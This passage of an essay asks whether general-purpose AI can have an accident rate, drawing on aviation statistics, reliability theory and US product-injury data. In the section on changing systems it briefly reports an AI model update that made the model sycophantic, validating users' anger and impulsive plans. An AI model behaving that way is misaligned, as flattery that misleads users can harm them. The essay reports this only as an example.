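# Whether general-purpose AI can have an accident rate

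## What an accident rate needs

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of activity in which they could have happened. Airlines report accidents per million flights and road agencies report deaths per distance driven, and both use these figures to compare years or operators. Artificial intelligence has no such figure in general use. Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI systems, but a count of reports cannot show whether the systems are becoming safer, because the use of AI is also growing. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, writes that reported harms could double in one year because systems fail more often, reporting has improved, detection has improved, or people use twice as much AI.

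The missing denominator is hardest to fill in for general-purpose AI. The term covers any AI system, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, that people can use for many tasks its maker did not list in advance. Someone who denies that such a system can have an accident rate may mean that nobody can define the rate, that one could define it but not measure it, or that one could measure it but learn nothing useful. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

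An accident here is an unintended event in which harm occurs. An error is a wrong or unwanted output, whether or not it harms anyone. A chatbot makes an error when it misstates the dose of a medicine, and an accident occurs if a patient takes that dose and falls ill. Exposure, the denominator of the rate, is the amount of activity in which the harm could have occurred.

Aviation and AI use "incident" differently. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced a public collection of AI failures called the AI Incident Database, explains the aviation usage with a cockpit fire. If the crew put the fire out quickly, it is an incident, meaning an event that substantially raised the risk of an accident. If it burns crew members before they put it out, it is an accident. AI databases use "incident" more broadly, to include accidents, near misses,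 deliberate misuse and alleged harm, so a total of AI incidents is not the numerator of an accident rate.

### Commercial flights in 2025

Commercial aviation has the best-known accident rate. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, down from 1.42 in 2024.

Each of the 51 accidents met a detailed definition. Somebody must have boarded the aircraft with the intention of flight. The flight must have been commercial, in an aircraft certified to take off at 5,700 kg or more, which excludes executive jets and test flights. Finally, somebody must have died, the operator must have had to write off the aircraft, or the aircraft must have suffered major structural damage costing more than $1 million or 10% of its reserve value, whichever is lower.

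The number changes with the definition of an accident. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in July 2026 that there were 85 accidents in about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million. Both bodies cover aircraft of the same weight class, and only IATA includes charters, yet ICAO's count is larger, probably because it counts more kinds of event as accidents. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch closely follows ICAO's international standard in its *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), under which a serious injury, such as a broken leg or one needing more than 48 hours in hospital, is enough to make an event an accident. If a passenger breaks a leg in turbulence aboard an undamaged aeroplane, that is therefore an accident under the British definition but not under IATA's. The two bodies' counts of fatal accidents moved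 in opposite directions from 2024 to 2025, with ICAO's falling from 10 to 4 and IATA's rising from 7 to 8.

### How much a small count can tell

The 51 accidents are a complete count, but the number still depends partly on luck. If every airline had flown the year again with the same care and equipment, the total would have been somewhat different. People usually want to use the rate to estimate the underlying tendency to have accidents, and for that the count needs an interval around it.

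The standard tool is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when they occur independently and at a constant, low rate. If the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly y events is e^(−μ) μ^y / y!. McGill University's course notes *intensity rates* (2022) show how to calculate a 95% interval for μ from an observed count. The lower limit is the value of μ at which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is 2.5%. The upper limit is the value at which the probability of a count at least as low is 2.5%. For six events, the interval is 2.20 to 13.06. Dividing both limits by the exposure gives the interval for the rate.

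Using a table of multipliers from the CDC, the US public health agency, we get limits of about 38 and 67 for the airline count of 51, so the rate lies between roughly 0.98 and 1.73 per million flights. The 2024 figure of 1.42 is well within that range, and the improvement from 1.42 to 1.32 could easily be chance. The same calculation on ICAO's 85 accidents gives about 1.8 to 2.8 per million. The two ranges do not quite touch, so the choice of definition changed the rate by more than chance plausibly would.

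The precision of an accident rate depends on the number of accidents counted. The margin of error in percent is roughly 200 divided by the square root of the count, so 25 accidents fix a rate to within about 40% and 400 accidents to within about 10%. Halving the margin takes four times as many accidents, and preventing accidents makes the rate harder to estimate precisely.

A count of zero needs separate treatment, because it is so easy to read as proof of safety. Suppose that each use of a system carries the same small probability p of an accident, and that the uses are independent. The probability of n uses without an accident is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

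n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n uses with no accident, we can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 3/n. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations, for example, can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting zero deaths in short series of keyhole operations to use the rule, which they credited to the statistician Hanley.

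Showing that an accident rate is below one in a million takes about three million accident-free uses. If one accident occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million uses. The world's airlines fly three million flights in roughly four weeks, and a popular chatbot can hold three million conversations in less time. But the chatbot's maker would have to know that none of those conversations led to harm, and a user who was harmed after following its advice may never report it.

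IATA's regional figures show that a year without accidents doesn't establish a low accident rate when there are few flights. In 2024, airlines registered in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, had no accidents with turboprop aircraft. In 2025 they had four, and the rate rose from 0 to 64.86 per million flights, which implies about 62,000 flights that year. If the airlines flew about as many in 2024, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on that year's rate at nearly 50 per million.

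### Five conditions

The arithmetic depends on several conditions that airlines have spent decades arranging. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a position paper that uses automated driving as its case, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a count of incidents supports a comparison only if the evaluator has specified the outcome, the exposure, the deployment conditions and how the data were recorded. The Poisson calculation also requires that the rate stay constant and that events not cluster. These requirements can be combined into five conditions for testing any proposed accident rate for AI.

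1. There is a countable unit of activity. A flight has a beginning and an end, and nobody argues about how many there were. AI in a hospital is less obliging. Santoro considers counting every output of the system, every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms would look hundreds of times rarer per output than per stay.

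2. The domain has boundaries. A rate holds for certain circumstances, and someone has to state them. IATA's world figure of 1.32 covers everything from 0.16 per million for airlines registered in North Asia to 7.86 for those registered in Africa, and a traveller who applied the average to either would be badly off. Makers of driverless cars write the boundary down as an operational design domain, the stated conditions (certain roads, speeds and weather) in which the car should work.

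3. The system stays the same long enough to compare. Exposure has to accumulate before the thing under study turns into something else. IATA's eight fatal accidents in 2025 have a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 15.8, too wide to say much about a single year, and to show a trend IATA goes to five-year averages: one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016, and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. A company that replaces its AI model every few months would go through many models in one such window.

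4. People agree on what the event is, and somebody reports it. The definition has to hold still too. IATA has not adjusted its $1 million damage threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder and milder damage now qualifies as an accident, and the published rate understates the improvement. Investigation is patchier than the tidy totals suggest. For accidents between 2019 and 2023, states completed only 63% of the reports that they owed under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, and in Africa 19%.

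5. The events are nearly independent. When they arrive in groups, a Poisson interval is too narrow. Fifty independent accidents give limits of about 37 and 66. If the fifty came as five batches of ten, each batch from a single cause, there are really only five independent events, and the limits widen to about 16 and 117. Deaths in air crashes show the effect plainly, since in 2025 one crash accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths in ICAO's figures, and for this reason the rates above count crashes and not bodies.

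The last condition may not hold for software, because every copy of a program has the same faults. Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, and investigators traced both crashes in part to the same flight-control software. (The AI Incident Database lists the two crashes as one incident, while an airline statistician would count two accidents.) A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one phrasing of a question may give it to everyone who uses that phrasing.

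Independence also matters for failures that no one has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for bounding the chance that the next input will produce a failure testers have not seen before, so that they can stop testing once the bound is low enough. The simplest version assumes that inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, much as the rule of three assumes about uses. Even then, the bound has to depend on what the tests find as well as how many are run, because failures might be spread over so many rare possibilities that nearly all of them remain unseen after any given number of tests.

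Transport meets these five conditions only approximately, as the aviation figures show, but people still find its accident rates useful. An argument that AI can't have an accident rate because it doesn't meet the conditions perfectly would also rule out the airlines' rate.

### Four rates for one system

Anyone calculating an accident rate for a general-purpose system must also choose how much to combine in a single number. A pooled rate for a chatbot would divide all its accidents by all its uses, whatever the task. A per-task rate covers one kind of task, such as summarising a medical visit. A per-domain rate covers one field of use or one kind of harm across many systems and users, such as fraud committed with faked video. A per-deployment rate covers one system installed in one setting for a stated purpose, such as a particular hospital's tool for drafting clinical notes.

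IATA's rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights also pools different risks, combining jets at 1.03 with turboprops at 4.08. It would rise if airlines flew more turboprops and fewer jets, even if no aircraft became more dangerous. A pooled rate for a chatbot would likewise depend on its operational profile, which is the demands it meets and each one's share of its use. But jets and turboprops both carry people or cargo from one airport to another, while a chatbot's uses have no such job in common.

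McGregor ran into this problem when he took the aviation records as a model for the AI Incident Database. He noted how hard it was to show whether incidents involving policing were becoming more or less frequent. A search for "policing" brought up 14 incidents, but there was no total of police uses of AI to compare them with. He responded by building a database that could take in kinds of failure nobody had foreseen, and he did not claim that a rate was impossible. But he explained why the aviation model would not simply carry over. Aviation accidents, he wrote, "share a well-defined operational context", whereas "intelligent systems can be applied to all contexts".

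## The case against a rate for open-ended use

Most arguments against an accident rate for general-purpose AI start from McGregor's contrast with aviation. Critics draw three different conclusions from it, and each needs its own evidence.

Someone who claims that the rate can't be defined has to show that, even with a transcript of every conversation and a full account of what each user did next, we couldn't say what to count or what to divide by. Someone who claims only that the rate can't be measured accepts that it has a definite value, even if no one will ever know it, as with the number of people who have died because they misread a map. A number can also be clearly defined and easy to measure but useless, like the average telephone number in Paris.

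### Uses without a boundary

The maker of a driverless car defines the conditions it is designed to drive in, known as its operational design domain, so an assessor knows what to test. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that general models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion have no such boundary, and that they have so many applications that evaluating their risks has become "intractable". She points to aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every kind of travel.

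Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a similar argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They wrote that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, an imagined system more intelligent than any that exists, so their argument applies to today's chatbots only to the extent that those are undefined in the same way.

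Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). He was responding to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of risks by 96 experts. In his view, safety is a property of a whole arrangement of software, people and procedures, not of a model on its own. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he holds that a claim about a piece of software's safety is meaningless without a specified context.

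These arguments support different conclusions. Khlaaf's objection about the number of applications implies that measuring a rate would take too much work. Dobbe's objection is that the question isn't fully defined. "How safe is this model?" has no answer, just as "how far away is Vienna?" has no answer without a starting point.

The work cited above, though, concerns how an assessor could show that a system is safe, while an accident rate is a count of what has already happened. IATA can count a crash that no engineer foresaw. Similarly, we can count the harms from a chatbot without listing everything it might do, although we have to recognise each harm and trace it to the chatbot, which may be very hard. But without a boundary on its uses, we have no reason to expect the same rate in new ones, since a million letters written without harm are poor evidence about the safety of its advice on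 drug doses.

Dobbe's own examples strengthen the case for some accident rates. He argues that reliability and safety are different. An accurate facial recognition system can do great harm when used by someone who wants to persecute a group. Aviation weather models are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because fresh measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. An error rate for the weather model would therefore be a poor guide to accidents, whereas IATA's accident rate already reflects the pilots, their training and the bad forecasts. A per-deployment rate for a hospital's note-drafting tool would likewise reflect the work of the doctors who check the notes. We can still count harm in a named setting even if Dobbe is right that a model's outputs alone can't tell us whether it is safe.

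Khlaaf also thinks general models can be assessed, and she proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. She calls it unproductive to presume that someone must first evaluate them for every conceivable task. The assessor picks an application, such as health or law, and identifies who uses the system, whom it affects, which part of it could fail, which protected groups could suffer, and which assets are at stake. The assessor then rates the severity and likelihood of each hazard. In one sample entry, a skin-cancer classifier may label a cancer harmless when the patient's skin tone was scarce in its training data. Khlaaf grades this hazard critical in severity and probable in frequency.

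This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can define a rate, because it replaces one boundless domain with many bounded ones, but it doesn't supply the rates. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods outside the scope of her paper and calls the failure probabilities of AI systems an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

Her remedy also covers only the uses that somebody intends. A hospital can say what its note-drafting tool is for, but a user of a public chatbot may start by asking for help with a letter to a landlord and finish by asking about chest pain. The chatbot's maker could sort conversations by task afterwards, but would still have to decide how to classify this one.

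### Outputs without a right answer

A newer objection concerns the numerator. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing that is not yet peer-reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) compare general-purpose AI with older systems that did one job. The developer of a face-matching system has to define the task in advance and collect examples with known answers, so measuring an error rate takes little extra work. A general model produces summaries, analysis and argument, and most of these have no agreed standard for a correct output.

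If a model summarises a witness statement for a police officer and leaves out the one detail that clears a suspect, the summary misleads even if every sentence in it is true. Relins and Birks conclude that accuracy cannot be quantified when the range of possible outputs is unbounded. They find problems even in programming, where checking should be easiest, citing Rein's 2025 tests of general models, in which code that passed automatic checks was often still unfit for use.

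The argument that nobody can measure an error rate is persuasive for tasks on which experts would disagree, but it has less force against an accident rate. If the police arrest the wrong person because of the summary, we can count the wrongful arrest as a harm without a theory of good summaries. An evaluator can also check something narrower, such as whether the summary omitted an alibi that was in the statement. This would give an error rate for missing alibis but leave the rest of the summary's quality unmeasured.

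But some harms are as contestable as the outputs. Relins and Birks point out that people dispute what counts as a biased assessment or a misleading framing. Such disputes would probably rule out a rate of misleading framings, but not necessarily a rate of wrongful arrests, because courts and police forces have procedures for deciding when an arrest was wrongful.

### Failures that are not random

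Software engineers have a much older reason to distrust failure rates. Brake pads wear out unpredictably, but engineers can measure how long they last on average. Software fails because of faults in its design rather than wear, and it fails again whenever the same circumstances recur. Khlaaf gives the example of two processes that wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Engineers call such failures systematic, meaning that only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar will remove the cause. She argues that measuring software safety as if failures were random is technically infeasible, and that attempting it does nothing to uncover the design faults.

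If she is right, there seems to be no accident rate to estimate. Confidence intervals and the rule of three both assume that each use carries some probability of harm, but a design fault is either present or absent.

Researchers in software reliability reply that chance enters through the inputs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a model in which a program starts with a finite number of faults, and nobody can predict when a user will supply an input that triggers one. A rate can still be estimated, just as a road engineer can estimate how many cars will hit a pothole in a day. Each fault has its own rate, which depends on how often its triggering inputs turn up, and these rates together make up the program's failure rate. Chatbots usually have a second source of chance, because they choose their words partly at random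 and may answer the same question well one time and badly the next.

So systematic failures can have a rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements where engineers treat the other risks numerically. But if the randomness comes from the inputs, the rate depends on how people use the program as well as on the program itself. They noted that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. Their argument therefore supports a rate for a given pattern of use, but not a single rate for every pattern.

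Littlewood and Strigini also found that evidence about a program's reliability takes more testing to gather as the program improves. Testers who repair each fault as it appears tend to find the frequent ones first, so the remaining faults are rare and hard to find, and repairing them makes less difference. In data from one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, from about 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total running time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

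Demonstrating a very low rate takes an impractical amount of testing. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of this kind prompted the 1993 paper. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the airliner requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine running continuously. Butler and Finelli, writing for NASA, considered testing a program as a sealed box and testing it with a model of its internal structure, and concluded that both require more testing than anyone could carry out. Better statistical methods would not help, because there is too little information for them to work with.

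For a chatbot's everyday harms, the limit on testing very low rates isn't the main obstacle, because a popular chatbot soon has the few million conversations needed to test a rate of one per million. The limit matters for catastrophes, where one event in a billion conversations might be far too many and nobody wants to measure the rate by waiting for catastrophes to happen. After three billion conversations without a catastrophe, a company could claim an upper bound of about one per billion, but the claim would hold only if users kept asking for the same kinds of thing and the system stayed the same.

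### Which group a conversation belongs to

Suppose a man of 70 asks a chatbot whether he can take a double dose of his blood thinner because he forgot yesterday's. We could estimate his chance of harm from how often harm follows all conversations, medical conversations, questions about missed doses, or questions about missed doses from people over 65. His question belongs to all four groups, and each gives a different frequency.

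Philosophers call this the reference class problem and associate it with Hans Reichenbach, who held that a probability is a frequency. He advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. But a narrower group usually has fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only this man's conversation, in which the frequency of harm is either zero or one.

If no group is privileged, a critic can argue that an AI accident rate has no definition, because dividing by "all conversations" is arbitrary and someone else could divide by something different and be just as right. But the same argument also works against airline accident rates. A passenger boarding a turboprop in Africa belongs to the groups of all passengers, turboprop passengers and passengers in Africa, and IATA's figures differ a great deal between these groups.

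The reference class problem affects much more than AI accident rates. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it arises in some form for every account of probability informative enough to guide our reasoning and decisions, not only for those that treat probabilities as frequencies. Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is that an event seems to have no single probability. He thinks we can dissolve it by recognising that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. "The probability of harm" is therefore incomplete until we add a condition, such as "given a question about a missed dose" or "given any conversation at all". The epistemological problem is deciding which of these probabilities to rely on, and he concedes that it remains.

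So the reference class problem gives no special reason to deny that a chatbot can have an accident rate. Whoever publishes the rate has to name the group. After that, the dispute is about whether the chosen group is useful, and Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, offers a way to judge this. Höltgen treats every probability as the output of some method of prediction, and every method involves a choice about what to look at. When doctors gave Angelina Jolie an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably looked up women with the same genetic mutation, and other doctors might have used another category. What matters is whether the predictions are calibrated, which means that over a set of events they add up to the number that occur:

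p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

Here each p is a predicted probability, and each y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration is useful to a person when it holds over events that matter equally to them.

On this test, a chatbot's pooled rate is good for some purposes and bad for others. A company might expect four harms per million conversations and hold 100 million conversations in a year. If about 400 harms occur and each costs the company roughly the same, the pooled rate is all it needs for its budget. That rate doesn't meet the needs of the man with the blood thinner, because for him it is like a weather forecast that gives the same chance of rain every day of the year. Höltgen points out that such a forecast can be calibrated, but that people can plan better with one that separates wet days from dry ones.

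The choice of group may be less of a problem when a system makes many predictions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, which concerns systems that estimate probabilities for many individuals at once, argues that statistical tools can then reduce the problem efficiently, though the individual case remains unsolved. The maker of a popular chatbot has enough conversations to try many groupings, but it usually lacks a record of which conversations ended in harm.

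### A shifting mix of uses

The pooled rate can rise even when every use of the system has become safer, which is a worse defect than being too general. Suppose, with invented figures, that people use a chatbot only for drafting, which causes 1 harm per million conversations, and for medical advice, which causes 50. If 95% of conversations are drafting, the pooled rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50, or 3.45 harms per million.

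| | Drafting: share and harms per million | Medical advice: share and harms per million | Pooled harms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95%, 1 | 5%, 50 | 3.45 |
| More medical advice | 80%, 1 | 20%, 50 | 10.8 |
| More medical advice, both uses 20% safer | 80%, 0.8 | 20%, 40 | 8.64 |

In the last row, the company has cut the risk of each use by a fifth, but the pooled rate is two and a half times what it was. A smaller change in use can also hide the improvement. If medical advice grows from 5% of conversations to just under 7%, the pooled rate stays at 3.45. The improvement may even cause the shift, since people who get good medical answers from a chatbot will probably ask it more medical questions.

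Everything in the example is defined, and we have assumed perfect measurement, so the argument supports the third claim, that the rate would be uninformative. Whether it is uninformative depends on what we want to learn. Harm per million conversations did rise, from 3.45 to 8.64, and a public health agency might need to know that, but the rise isn't evidence that the chatbot got worse.

To tell whether the chatbot got better, we can look at the two per-task rates, both of which fell by 20%. Or we can apply the new rates to the old mix of tasks, which gives 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.76, also a 20% drop. This second method, a simple case of weighting task rates by an operational profile, requires a record of how often people use the system for each task. The company can compile that record from its own logs more easily than it can find out who came to harm.

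The same difficulty can arise within each task. "Medical advice" includes questions about sore throats and questions about blood thinners, and if the second kind becomes more common, the rate for medical advice may rise even though the answers to both kinds have improved. Splitting the category again leaves fewer harms in each group, which widens the margin of error. An analyst therefore has to stop splitting while the groups are still mixed.

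### A system that keeps changing

The chatbots being compared change, as well as the mix of uses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, counted 17 changes of leading model from February 2024 through June 2026, with models leading for a median of about seven weeks. IATA, by comparison, uses five-year averages to show a trend in accident rates.

A hospital may go on using a model for months after it loses the lead, so the count measures how fast the frontier moves and exaggerates the turnover in any one deployment. But a model can change while keeping its name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were then using. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic and more likely to validate users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. An accident rate for "GPT-4o in April 2025"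 would have combined the records of two systems that behaved differently.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) treats change as a basic difference between AI and ordinary machinery. Companies fine-tune their models and replace them with new releases, and an advanced system might one day rewrite itself. The paper concludes that the standard calculation of the mean time between failures is insufficient for such systems. It compares assessing their risk to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

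The system's instability supports two of the three claims. The system may change before anyone has collected enough evidence to measure its accident rate, and a published rate may describe a system that people no longer use. Insurers face the second problem when they set prices from past insurance claims.

The amount of evidence available after seven weeks depends on how much people use the system. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would have 49 million in that time. If its true rate were 3.45 harms per million conversations, we should expect about 169 harms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 15%. A successor that was 20% safer would cause about 135 in its own seven weeks, and the difference of 34 is at the edge of what chance could explain. If only one harm in ten were reported, we would be comparing about 17 harms with about 14, too few to tell the two models apart.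 For a system this popular, seven weeks is just about long enough, and under-reporting is the bigger problem. At the same rate, a tool with a thousand uses a day would need years to produce even a handful of harms.

Reliability researchers have methods for software that changes. A reliability growth model estimates a program's current reliability from the times between successive failures, with a repair after each one. Littlewood and Strigini thought that such models often gave accurate predictions for modest reliability goals, as long as future use resembled past use. But most of the models assume that repairs succeed. A repair that introduces a new fault could make the program worse by any amount, and the only way to regain confidence seems to be to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure from the repair. The assumption that repairs succeed is harder to accept for a language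 model, because an update can alter its behaviour in thousands of situations at once. The GPT-4o update, for example, made the model worse.

One way around this is to attach the rate to a service rather than a model. IATA publishes an accident rate for the airline industry even though airlines constantly replace aircraft and hire new crews. Harms per million ChatGPT conversations in 2025 would be meaningful in the same sense, and would include the effects of bad updates. The rate would show how well OpenAI had managed a changing product. How well it predicted the next year's rate would depend on whether OpenAI kept testing and releasing models in much the same way, and on what people used them for.

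Where historical data are scarce or missing, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each estimate. In the drafting and medical example, both 3.45 and 8.64 lie between 1 and 10 harms per million, so that band would still be correct after the mix shifted, but it would hide both the shift and the 20% improvement. Assessors would also have to estimate the band from test results and reasoning about how harm could occur, and they could check their estimate only by counting accidents.

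## How harm is counted for electricity, power tools and paid work

Nobody can list everything people do with electricity, with a table saw or in an hour of paid work, but US government agencies publish rates of harm for all three without counting uses. They divide the harm by the number of people, saws or hours, largely because those are the numbers they can get.

### Electrocutions per million people

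The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency that oversees the safety of household goods, tracks deaths from electric shock. *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) estimates that about 100 people a year died in accidental electrocutions involving consumer products from 2018 to 2020. That is 0.311 deaths per million people a year, adjusted for the changing ages of the population.

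The census supplies the denominator, so most of the work is in counting the deaths. The National Center for Health Statistics had 281 records of electrocutions for 2020, and CPSC had 256 death certificates. CPSC staff looked for deaths that were accidental, unrelated to work and involved a consumer product. The death of a man who drills into a live cable at home counts because the drill is a consumer product, but the death of a man who touches an overhead power line with his hand does not. Only 50 certificates for 2020 clearly qualified. Many others lacked essential details, such as whether the victim was at work. The staff divided these in proportion and scaled the result to the national total to get an estimate of about 90.

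Almost half of the deaths in that estimate are therefore ones that nobody has individually confirmed as belonging in it. The rules for which deaths to count can matter even more. CPSC changed its rules in the 2000s, and its estimate fell from about 170 deaths a year to about 60, even for years it had already counted under the old rules.

The rate was 0.178 per million in 2011 and 0.197 in 2017, then jumped to 0.347 in 2018. The pooled rate alone could not explain the jump, but the breakdown by product pointed to fractal wood burning, in which hobbyists use high-voltage current, often from microwave oven parts, to burn patterns into wood. The certificates record no such deaths before 2016 but 54 from 2018 to 2020, about a third of the product deaths on file for those years. The yearly average on file rose from 35 in 2011–2017 to 55 in 2018–2020; without these deaths, it would have risen only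 from 33 to 37.

Probably no microwave oven manufacturer intended its product to be used for wood burning. Deaths from that use still raised the death rate, because a death certificate records how someone died whether or not anyone foresaw it.

The product figures are counts, not rates. Over the ten years, CPSC had 66 deaths on file involving appliances and 22 involving ladders. Hanway and colleagues don't estimate how much time people spend with either, so we can't tell from these figures which is more dangerous to use. The counts were enough to identify wood burning as a new hazard.

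Electricity has a natural unit of use, the kilowatt-hour, which household meters already record. CPSC doesn't divide deaths by it, and it would be a poor measure of exposure. A heater uses far more energy in an evening than a lamp with a frayed cord, but the lamp is more likely to kill someone. If households switched to electric cars and electric heating, deaths per kilowatt-hour would fall even if every cord and socket stayed as dangerous as before.

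People often compare coal, nuclear and wind power by deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours). These comparisons count deaths from generating electricity, such as those of miners, power-station workers and people who breathe polluted air, and divide them by the energy that the power stations produce. This makes sense for choosing between power stations, since they all make the same product. It has no bearing on deaths at the socket, because the danger of a shock doesn't depend on how the electricity was generated.

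CPSC's figures also exclude electrocutions at work. Deaths per million people would be a misleading measure of an electrician's risk, because most people don't do electrical work for a living. It is better to divide by the number of electricians or the hours they work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this kind of denominator for workplace deaths from all causes. It counted 5,070 in 2024, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers.

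### Estimating injuries from a sample of hospitals

Most injuries aren't fatal, so they can't be counted from death certificates. According to CPSC's *Death and Injury Report 2024*, no ongoing system measures the total number of injuries from consumer products in the United States. CPSC uses its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) to estimate how many reach a hospital. The data come from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals, a probability sample of the more than 5,000 in the country, according to CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions*.

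Each injury in the sample has a weight. If 20 hospitals are sampled from a group of 1,000 similar ones, each sampled hospital represents 50, and each injury it treats counts as 50. CPSC adds up the weights to get a national estimate, after adjusting them for hospitals that fail to report, as 23 of the 100 sampled hospitals did in 2024.

CPSC estimated from 1,457 recorded cases that there were 84,030 injuries involving powered home workshop saws in 2024, or 25.0 per 100,000 people. Each case represented about 58 injuries on average. CPSC puts the standard error at 8% of the estimate, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 71,000 to 97,000. That is a margin of about 16%, compared with the 5% or so that chance alone would have given if the 1,457 cases had been a complete count.

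Unlike the voluntary reports that regulators collect on the side effects of medicines, a sample of this kind doesn't depend on the victim or the doctor deciding to report the injury. It does miss people who go to their own doctor or treat themselves at home. CPSC doesn't have to prove causes, because it counts injuries "associated with (but not necessarily caused by)" a product. A single injury can count towards up to three products.

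Injuries per head of population don't measure how dangerous a product is to use, because they don't account for how many people use it or how often. In 2024, beds, mattresses and pillows were associated with 331.1 emergency-department injuries per 100,000 people, and chainsaws with 10.0, but almost everyone uses a bed every day and most people never use a chainsaw. These figures can help someone plan emergency care or find the products involved in the most injuries, but they don't help someone decide whether to buy a chainsaw.

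CPSC is replacing NEISS with a new system, NEISS-R. CPSC (2026) announced in July that NEISS-R would be fully working by the start of 2027, with electronic records from hospitals in all 50 states. NEISS dates from 1972 and draws on roughly 70 hospitals, with none in 14 states, which has made it slow to pick up rare or new hazards. Consumer Reports' *Product injury data should be modernized* supports the aim but objects to the collection of patients' medical records. The new sample should give better estimates, but for the first few years it may be hard to tell a real rise in injuries from an effect of the change.

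### Injuries per table saw

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the operator pushes wood into it. In 2003 Stephen Gass and others connected with SawStop, a company whose saws stop the blade when it touches skin, asked CPSC to require this kind of protection. After two decades of study, the agency published a revised proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). It would require new saws to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe standing in for a finger moves towards the spinning blade at one metre per second.

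CPSC measured the risk as the number of injuries per table saw in use. From 655 NEISS cases, it estimated that contact with the blade caused 30,000 injuries in 2021. Nobody keeps a register of table saws, so CPSC calculated the number in use from annual sales and assumptions about how long saws last: an average of 10 years for a light bench saw, 17 for a contractor saw and 24 for a heavy cabinet saw. This gave 10.04 million saws and a rate of 29.9 injuries per 10,000 saws a year, or one for every 335 saws.

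CPSC gives a 95% interval of 24.0 to 35.7, but this covers only the uncertainty from sampling injuries and treats the number of saws as exact. There is reason to doubt that number. The rate for 2020 was 39.1, and part of the drop to 29.9 comes from an increase of 1.2 million in the estimated number of saws. CPSC's highest annual shipment figure for 2018 to 2020 is 995,000, and some old saws must have worn out in 2021, so either sales jumped that year or something in the estimate changed.

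Much of the dispute over the rule was about whether an existing safety measure had already reduced injuries. Since January 2010, a voluntary standard from Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing body, had required new table saws to have an improved, modular blade guard. CPSC argued that the guards had not reduced injuries. Most saws in use came to have the new guards, but the injury rate per 10,000 saws was 34.7 in 2010, 37.2 in 2015 and 39.1 in 2020, with no statistically significant trend through 2021.

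CPSC's own special study of injuries in 2017 pointed the other way. It found that the risk of injury was 7.19 times as high on saws that did not meet the standard as on saws that did. If that were right, and half the saws in use had the new guards, the pooled rate should have been

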